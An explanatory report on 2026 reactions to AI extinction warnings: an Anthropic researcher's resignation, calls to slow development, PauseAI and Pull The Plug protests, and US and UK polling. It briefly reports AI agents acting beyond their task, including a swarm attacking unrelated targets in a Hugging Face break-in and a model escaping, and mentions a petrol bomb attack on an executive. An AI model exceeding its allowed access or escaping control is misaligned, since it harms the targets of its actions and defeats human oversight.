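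Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, then said the view was common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she had worked before. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the chance of extinction but said he found the current pace of AI development frightening. Coxon said on CNN the next evening that he feared AI that could make itself more intelligent, not what current models could do. Hinton said on the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

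The message changed as it spread. Coxon had given a date, the end of the decade, but no probability. Hubinger had given a probability for the ten years to 2036. Ten days later, in the London newspaper article *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) wrote of warnings about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. This combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and described a considerably more urgent danger than Hubinger had.

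Forlini complained that Coxon had been vague. Coxon offered no emails or screenshots, named no project that someone could shut down and no manager who had ignored a warning, and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without proof of specific negligence. They were right that a regulator could do little with his posts. His narrower claim, about what the people building AI believe, gained some support when his former colleagues backed it under their own names. But Zeteo's collection of nine such people, including Coxon, is not a survey, and staff who thought him foolish had less reason to post.

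Security specialists were calmer about the summer's incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that they had generally been security failures, which people have decades of practice in reducing. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, a rival firm, was less sure that the old practices would work against 10,000 coordinated agents. Neither disputed that the incidents called for tighter oversight, which a person can support without having an opinion about extinction.

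### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic had made a similar appeal in June, and Sam Altman had said in July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. This time, rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Altman agreed that they needed to control the pace of frontier development. Even TheWrap, a Hollywood trade publication, covered the exchange in Murphy's (2026) *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

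The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* gives Amodei's reasons. He described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a swarm that had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted common safety standards and some form of cooperation with governments, and he promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman said he would accept similar oversight.

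Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than the opinion in it. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, and he had signed the employees' appeal in July. Musk and Altman agreed with him but promised little. Neither reply named a speed or a date, and the outside evaluators whom Altman accepted would check a company's safety practices but would not hold it to a slower pace. OpenAI next paused its training on 20 September, because another model had escaped.

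Asked about the calls the next day, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. During the same weeks, he threatened companies that slowed down, and companies signed a voluntary accord with him at the end of the month.

### PauseAI UK, from two people to a thousand

PauseAI, an international campaign group founded in 2023, wants developers to stop building more powerful AI until someone can show that it is safe. Its first British protest took place that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller told Foot that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only protesters. In October 2023, PauseAI's *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised protests in seven places in six countries. By the spring of 2025, none of the British group's protests had drawn 50 people.

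By then Miller was working on PauseAI UK nearly full-time. The group costs about £100,000 a year to run and spends much of its effort on Parliament, according to its own account, *One year of PauseAI UK*. In August 2025 it published a letter from 63 politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. A couple of months later the institute got early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. This is the closest the group has come to showing that it changed a company's decision, but nobody at Google has credited the letter, and the institute had its own reasons for asking.

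On 28 February 2026 the group and several other organisations marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They wanted the companies' chief executives to say publicly that they would support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international rules. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while one of the organisers counted 500 over the day.

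Coxon's posts drew far more people to the campaign. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up within days. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold because she expects AI to end humanity within two years, helped to organise an emergency protest. On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand an international treaty that would halt the training of the most advanced models. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that one marcher compared the proposal to the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

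Before a sudden surge in sign-ups, PauseAI UK had estimated very roughly that its crowds doubled every seven months. At that rate, a February crowd of 300 would have grown to about 710 by 21 November, and a crowd of 500 to almost 1,200. The actual crowd was between those figures, so the march was roughly as large as the old trend predicted, despite the surge. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up, and all of them lived in Britain, at most one in 20 marched. Attendance is a better test than sign-ups of how much people care, because marching takes up a Saturday and filling in a form takes a minute.

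### Pull The Plug and the question of who decides

Another organiser in February was Pull The Plug, which Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up a few months before. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists present-day complaints: surveillance, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work to train models and the environmental cost of data centres. It argues that women and minorities suffer most. Many who came in February shared these concerns. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours sewing a flag that called AI a thief, and a musician thought that the state should license AI only for worthwhile uses.

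Lurken saw no need to choose between the two sets of worries, and the joint march went well enough, but in the autumn the groups held separate marches. Hundreds of people joined Pull The Plug's march with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

The groups differ in their demands as well as in the harms they protest against. PauseAI wants a particular result, an agreement under which an international agency decides when developers may safely build more powerful systems. Any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, and governments could enforce the agreement by controlling the concentrated supply of AI chips. Pull The Plug instead wants a procedure in which citizens' assemblies make legally binding decisions on how AI develops.

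Pull The Plug and PauseAI can march together to demand that AI companies slow down, because the companies currently accept neither a pause nor an assembly. The groups would have more trouble agreeing on a bill, since Pull The Plug wants an assembly to decide and PauseAI wants a pause. If an assembly heard evidence for six weekends and voted to let superintelligence go ahead, Pull The Plug would have what it asked for, but the result would be a disaster for PauseAI. If governments privately agreed to a pause without consulting the public, PauseAI would have what it asked for and Pull The Plug would not.

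### What caused the surge

Judging by timing alone, the resignation is the most likely of 2026's events to have caused the surge in September. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot. But more eminent people had signed a statement with the same message in 2023. If Coxon's words had been enough by themselves, that statement should have had a similar effect.

Forlini suggests that the Hugging Face break-in had changed things by giving people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Many people were also already uneasy about jobs and data centres. Coxon sounded certain, and Anthropic's head of alignment science immediately backed him up. These explanations are compatible, and there is no way to know how far the posts would have spread in September without the break-in. Coxon told *Wired* that the break-in had helped push him to speak, so it may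 have increased attention by influencing him as well as his audience.

PauseAI UK's theory of its own growth assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these amounts form a bell curve across the population. As models improve, more people pass their threshold. The group therefore relies mainly on AI's progress to persuade people, and concentrates on giving worried people something to do. The theory fits the gradual growth up to the summer fairly well, but models did not improve enough in the second week of September to push tens of thousands of people past their thresholds at once.

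An older model explains sudden jumps better. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person will act alone, another will act once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. When the first person acts, everyone else follows. But if the person who needs one predecessor is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person acts and nobody joins in, although the other 99 people are the same as before. On this account, a warning can fail in one year and spread in another even if people are about as worried as they were. The replies from Anthropic and OpenAI staff look rather like such a sequence, and the July appeal may have prepared the way by showing more than a thousand employees that their colleagues were worried too. John Schulman, one of the best-known signatories, said he signed to spread that kind of common knowledge.

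It is even harder to say what moved the politicians. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by 12 September more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards. Campaigners had found almost as many for the letter about DeepMind a year earlier, so much of that support was probably there before Coxon spoke. On 15 September Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress that the government had to heed the warnings of people at the forefront of the technology. She seems to have had the insiders in mind more than the marchers. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that Burnham urged world leaders to agree common safeguards, little more than a week after a thousand people had marched to his door.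 He had not adopted PauseAI's demand for a halt. Britain was also dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks at the time, and would have had reason to act even if nobody had marched.

### Distraction and marketing

Since 2023, critics have objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power, all of which they blamed on identifiable companies. The Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, made a similar complaint about the whole field, which it thought served institutions in rich countries. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how researchers who have never lived as he has could know what would benefit him.

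In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain that tested whether alarm about AI's future risks crowds out concern about its present harms. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, and others read about AI's benefits or its immediate harms. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

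That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't apply to a parliament's timetable or a foundation's budget, where time or money spent on one danger is unavailable for another. Even so, the February march suggests that the competition need not be fierce. Campaigners for each cause made up about half the crowd, and each group got a larger protest than it could have held alone.

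A second objection is that the warnings are advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when its staff began to discuss extinction on X. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, had made a related charge in 2023, saying that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they hoped for rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away.

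Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that he would gladly burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo questioned whether he would still feel that way once the shares were worth billions. Such assurances don't settle much, because a cynical employee could give them as easily as a sincere one. People with nothing to sell, such as Bengio, give the same warning, and Coxon left a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world to make his, which is better evidence of sincerity. Hubinger's reply is also hard to read as advertising, because few companies would choose to tell future shareholders that they had no plan for controlling their main product.

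The charge is stronger against chief executives. An executive who calls for everyone to slow down looks responsible and loses nothing if no one does. But the motive for a warning does not determine whether it is true. Tobacco companies had bad motives for doubting that smoking causes cancer, but the evidence about smoking refuted them.

### Should safety advocates court a mass movement?

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to build a popular movement. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that the safety community's main assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and a vague but wide public sympathy for regulation, and that a badly run movement could waste both. He expects such a movement to take on every grievance about AI. Legislators would then drop the demands about extinction risk first, because the proposals that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data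 centres, have little to do with it. He concedes that the present arrangement isn't healthy and that insiders are bad at talking to everyone else.

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this anti-politics. He expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law eventually, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape it. The industry is already taking part. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, several hundred times PauseAI UK's annual spending. A cause that cannot match that money needs voters, and McCoy thinks concerns about jobs, children and surveillance will mobilise them, while talk of extinction won't. Polls that rank extinction near the bottom of people's worries about AI support him.

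The rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009 provide good evidence that protests can influence legislators. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. The dry places had bigger rallies and later gave Republicans more votes, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. Since the rain had nothing to do with local opinion, the size of the rallies must have made some of the difference. However, the Tea Party could work through one of the two main parties, while AI safety has supporters and opponents in both.

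Leicht's fear that demands will be dropped is reasonable, but it also applies to lobbying, where negotiators trade clauses away. PauseAI addresses this by putting its demand in its name. Its volunteers may talk about job losses with someone who has lost a job, but it would be hard for them to campaign for a pause and then settle for a bill about chatbots for children. A movement tied to a specific demand will probably remain smaller than one that welcomes everybody.

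The other danger is violence. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction and had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and harassment. Some people on social media with no evident interest in AI safety cheered the attack.

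What campaigners say can make this worse. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that an informed public would want the companies shut down. Someone who is sure that everyone will die unless the companies are stopped might take the original remark literally.

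Transformer's article argues that organising lowers the risk of violence because it gives frightened people something better to do. It cites the climate movement, which spread an alarming message to millions without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because climate change unfolds over decades, and a person who expects to die within two years may feel that petitions would take too long.

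Safety advocates can no longer decide whether the public hears about extinction. Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience without any movement behind them, and some of those readers will have been lonely, angry and convinced. For them, the alternative to a group that forbids violence and asks them to visit their member of parliament is no group at all. Such a group also has its own interest in restraining them. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the American civil rights era found that white voters who lived near peaceful Black-led protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved away. An attack on one executive would leave every other developer still training its models, and it might lose the campaign the voters it needed to stop them.

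## What the public thinks, and what polls can settle

Many voters already share the worries of AI safety campaigners. In polls from autumn 2026, most Americans said that AI was developing too fast and that the companies building it should face stricter rules. Far fewer ranked AI among their most important issues, and on some questions support depended heavily on the wording.

### American polls in autumn 2026

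Several national polls came soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, while warnings of extinction were still in the news. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Even more adults, 86%, would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed the idea. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

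AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

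CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September found a wide gap between the parties. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

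In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 66% support for more regulation and 12% support for less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it interviewed also wanted more regulation. So did 62% of frequent AI users, which makes it hard to attribute the result to fear of an unfamiliar product.

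### Where the wording matters

Pollsters agree that many more Americans think AI is moving too fast than too slowly. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters said its use was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly. AP-NORC's result was nearly the same. The share who think AI is moving too fast is less certain. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, while *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports half of voters in a September poll.

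The results differ much more on whether to stop development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

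Opinion may have changed in the year between the two surveys, but the questions also measured different things. Someone who would accept a pause but prefers a slowdown counts as supporting a pause in the first survey but not in the second. Roughly two-thirds of Americans may therefore be willing to accept a pause, while it is the first choice of fewer than a third. The choice of question could also determine whether a government finds the "strong public support" that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for before anyone builds superintelligence.

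Leaving out an answer option can also make people appear to have a preference they don't hold. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would better handle AI, 51% named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so nearly everyone picked a party. AP-NORC let people answer that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and 39% chose that answer, compared with 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans.

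### Did support for regulation really rise?

Navigator's 66% was six points higher than its result in December 2025. Each poll reaches only a small part of the population, so two polls can differ by several points by chance, even if nobody has changed their mind. The margin of error is usually set so that 95% of random samples would give a result within that distance of the true figure.

For a change between two polls, the margin is

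1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two results and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people interviewed. Navigator usually interviews about 1,000 registered voters at a time. With 1,000 in each poll, and results of 0.60 and 0.66, the formula gives 0.042, or 4.2 points. A rise of six points is larger than that.

The formula assumes a perfectly random sample, which no pollster gets. Young people, for example, may answer less often than old people, so pollsters give more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. CBS News (2026) weighted its May survey on AI by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting makes a sample more representative, but it also makes the result less precise, because the result depends more heavily on a few people's answers. Statisticians measure this loss of precision as a "design effect". The Annenberg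 Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults, which widened its margin of error from about 2.7 points to 3.48.

If Navigator's polls had the same design effect, the margin for the change would grow by a factor of √1.67, to about 5.5 points. The six-point rise would still slightly exceed it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. But the unrounded rise could be smaller. A rise from 60.4% to 65.5% would also appear as six points, and it would fall within the margin. With fewer than about 830 people in each poll, even a full six-point rise would fall within the margin.

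Support for regulation probably did rise, then. Another pollster, Quinnipiac University (2026), found that the share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. That increase came before the summer's break-ins and warnings, so those events cannot explain the whole trend. Quinnipiac also found in September that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March.

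A poll's margin of error does not account for people who never answer. AP-NORC (2026) drew its July 2026 poll from a standing panel. About 24.9% of the households it approached had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the panel members it invited completed the survey. Combined and adjusted for weighting, these rates mean that about 7.4% of the people AP-NORC originally wanted to reach took part. If people who distrust institutions avoid surveys and also dislike regulation, a poll could overstate support for regulation, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not correct the error.

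### Concern without priority

A poll of 3,008 registered voters, held from 29 May to 3 June 2026, measured both concern about AI and its salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, a share only slightly higher than among all voters.

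Saying that the public doesn't care is probably too harsh. A parent who cannot pay the rent may put the cost of living first and still be frightened of AI. Others may think no politician can do anything about extinction, or may agree with an alarming survey statement without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

Estimates of AI's salience are higher when polls let people name more issues. The lowest estimate comes from the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

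| Source | What the poll measured | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | What drove people's vote in November 2026 | 1% |
| Jain | Two top issues, May and June | 6% |
| Navigator Research | Five priorities for the president and Congress, October | 21% |
| EconoTimes, on AP-NORC's October poll | Any number of issues important to their vote | 35% |

All of these polls put AI well behind the economy. In Navigator's, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, and in AP-NORC's, 85% named the economy. But the share of Navigator's respondents who made AI a priority has risen quickly, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes.

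How much an issue matters to voters helps to explain why Congress can decline to act on a popular policy. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Inflation came first with 93%, and AI and data centres together got 6%. A legislator who believes that forecast has little to fear from opposing AI rules that most constituents want.

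### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped them in important races, and exit polls offer some support. More than half of voters called data centres a major factor, and most people who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

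But most Republicans did not want a data centre in their area either, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. If the issue had been strong enough to change many votes, we would expect more of them to have voted for someone else. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, found that about four in ten considered the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

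The results of the AI industry's political spending don't settle what the public thinks about AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, lost their races. But the president's approval rating had been as low as 32% in September, so many of those candidates might have lost regardless of their or their backers' views on AI.

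Voters had a much clearer effect where they could vote on data centres directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Voters choosing a senator have to weigh AI against prices, health care and war, which they don't have to do when voting on a data centre.

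Those votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI safety, however, because someone can vote against a data centre over its local or environmental effects and have no view on whether a frontier model should pass a safety test. Residents complained about electricity bills and water, and people in Buchanan's focus groups described the buildings as "soulless". *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a separate AP-NORC survey in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

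Collective consent, as Häggström describes it, would require an election centred on AI risk. The midterms were not centred on it, so neither the winners nor the AI companies can treat the result as the public's decision about catastrophic risk.

### Whom people trust to set the rules

Americans who want more regulation often distrust the people who would write it. About 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University, and only 3% have a lot. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, nearly unchanged since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the main exceptions, with 57% confident. In AP-NORC's September poll, only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

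Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside government and the AI industry. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey also favoured scientific bodies and regulators over companies, but international scientific organisations were among their most popular choices. The reference to the United Nations may explain some of the difference, since an American could trust foreign scientists but object to a body that answers to foreign governments.

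These answers do not show that people want specialists to make the whole decision. The phrase "independent experts" sounds attractive but does not specify who would appoint the experts, who would pay them or whether they could block a release. A respondent may picture a professor with no connection to AI companies, but many people qualified to test a frontier model have worked for such companies.

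### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In the first months of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the United States and Italy, half were more concerned. The median across all countries was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%. In most countries, many people were equally concerned and excited.

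Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Most leading AI developers are American, so people abroad depend heavily on a government that they cannot vote out and that most of them do not trust to regulate AI effectively.

British opinion on safeguards looks much like American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024. Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years before. And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk of harm. Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, and opinion may have hardened since.

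### How experts and the public differ

Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 and published the results in 2025. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Far more experts than members of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (56% versus 17%). About three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with only a quarter of the public.

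64% of the public expected AI to reduce employment over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The experts may know better what the technology can do, but they also work in a field that pays well when AI succeeds, and building language models does not make someone an authority on how AI will affect jobs such as truck driving.

The two groups agreed much more about regulation. Pew found that 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. So the public's wish for stricter rules can't simply be a mistake that technical knowledge would correct.

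Most of Pew's experts were not safety specialists, and the survey did not focus on extinction. A larger survey in late 2023, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. The typical researcher thought such an outcome unlikely, whereas 27% of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. But 5% is more than twice the 2% risk that Scott Aaronson would accept in exchange for continued AI development, so a researcher could consider the voters too pessimistic and still want much stricter safeguards than exist now.

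Since those surveys, Gallup (2026) has found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of becoming more positive, with the sharpest change among young adults. Some experts also seem to have become less positive. In July, AI company employees signed an appeal for a way to slow development, though people who sign an appeal are not a random sample of their profession.

### From polls to policy

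Campaigners often use polls to argue directly for laws. They point out that large majorities want developers to meet independent safety standards. They argue that a democratic government should do what a large and lasting majority wants unless it has a good reason not to, and conclude that governments should impose the standards.

One objection to relying on polls is that people will give opinions on things they know nothing about. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the Cincinnati residents they surveyed gave an opinion on whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. Few of Quinnipiac's respondents could have explained what an independent safety standard for a frontier model would contain.

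People may not need to understand the technology to have a reasonable view on whether AI companies should judge their own safety. Airline passengers can't judge the design of a wing, but they can reasonably want someone other than the manufacturer to check it. The public's lack of technical knowledge is a much stronger objection to using a poll to settle technical details, such as how many hours of testing a model needs or which capabilities should trigger a review.

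Polls also rarely make people choose between things they value. Quinnipiac's question mentions slower development, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slowdown is an additional benefit of the standards. A harder question would mention a drawback they cared about, such as waiting longer for new medicines or falling behind China. AP-NORC's September poll offers limited evidence of how people might answer. About eight in ten gave high importance to human control of AI, about half to technological innovation, and slightly fewer than half to competition with China. However, people rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

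Some people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. In an American experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Most people in each group agreed with the statement they were given.

Advocacy groups' polls are especially open to this objection. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples in the question. Of those surveyed, 63% said yes. A compilation by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) includes a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI on the grounds that its risks were so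 large. The question gave voters a reason to support regulation but no reason to oppose it.

People's tendency to agree with statements can't explain the results of more balanced questions. AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, which gave people no statement to agree with. Those who said too fast outnumbered those who said too slowly by eight to one. Navigator let people choose between more regulation and less, and they preferred more by over five to one. Even if leading questions inflated the 86% support for safety standards by 20 points, a clear majority would still favour them.

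Polls give governments a good reason to require some independent check on frontier developers, and officials who refuse should explain why. But polls don't establish what the check should be. Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before company leaders signed the White House Accord, which provides for an outside auditor but cannot be enforced. A company could claim to be doing what the public wanted, but the poll asked about requiring companies to meet standards, which the accord does not do. If the accord became law, polls would be much less help in deciding how strict the auditor should be. To learn how long people would delay a useful medical model for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe, a government would have to ask them about that choice, show them the evidence, and give them time to think.

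## How experts outside the companies take part

When Navigator Research asked Americans whom they would trust to regulate AI, independent experts were the most popular choice. Independent experts are fairly easy to find in medicine or aviation, because university researchers can study a published drug trial or the wreck of an aircraft. A researcher outside a frontier AI developer usually can't examine its newest model or the records of how that model behaved in training. Outside experts therefore also need access to the evidence, most of which belongs to the companies.

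### What different experts know

AI safety requires some knowledge that is unrelated to training models. Computer security specialists have spent decades keeping intruders out, although Hall points out that those intruders were human and needed sleep. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits thinks alignment looks much harder than his own work, and that better security may be an easier place to start. Security specialists can help contain a model even if nobody knows how to give it good aims.

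Economists study effects that no laboratory test can measure, such as what happens to wages when thousands of firms adopt the same system at once. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that an open letter in July 2026 called for action on the economic disruption that AI might soon cause (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Lawyers can tell whether a company's promise to give outsiders access is enforceable, and what a confidentiality clause would stop those outsiders from publishing.

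Social scientists who have never trained a model can still find flaws in a company's safety argument when the evidence includes a survey. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

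METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report. The review therefore improved the company's reasoning about a model that customers were already using.

### Two scientific panels

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. Its writers review published research and write a long assessment of what it shows. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, although many of the report's writers work at American universities.

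Governments choose these advisers but don't control the text. The panel gives technical feedback, and the writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, decide how to use it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also commented on a draft. By contrast, governments approve, line by line, the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This can weaken the wording, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown. Bengio and his colleagues had more freedom, but no government has to stand by what they wrote.

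They also had to choose which risks to cover. The 2026 edition focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The narrower scope allows more depth, but a minister who reads only the new edition might conclude that experts no longer worry about the other harms, when the writers left them to other assessments.

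Where experts disagree, the writers set out the competing views. Computer Weekly reports that some expect new work to offset job losses, while others think widespread adoption of AI would significantly reduce employment and wages. This is more honest than a forced consensus, but a minister can't tell from "some" and "others" how many experts hold each view.

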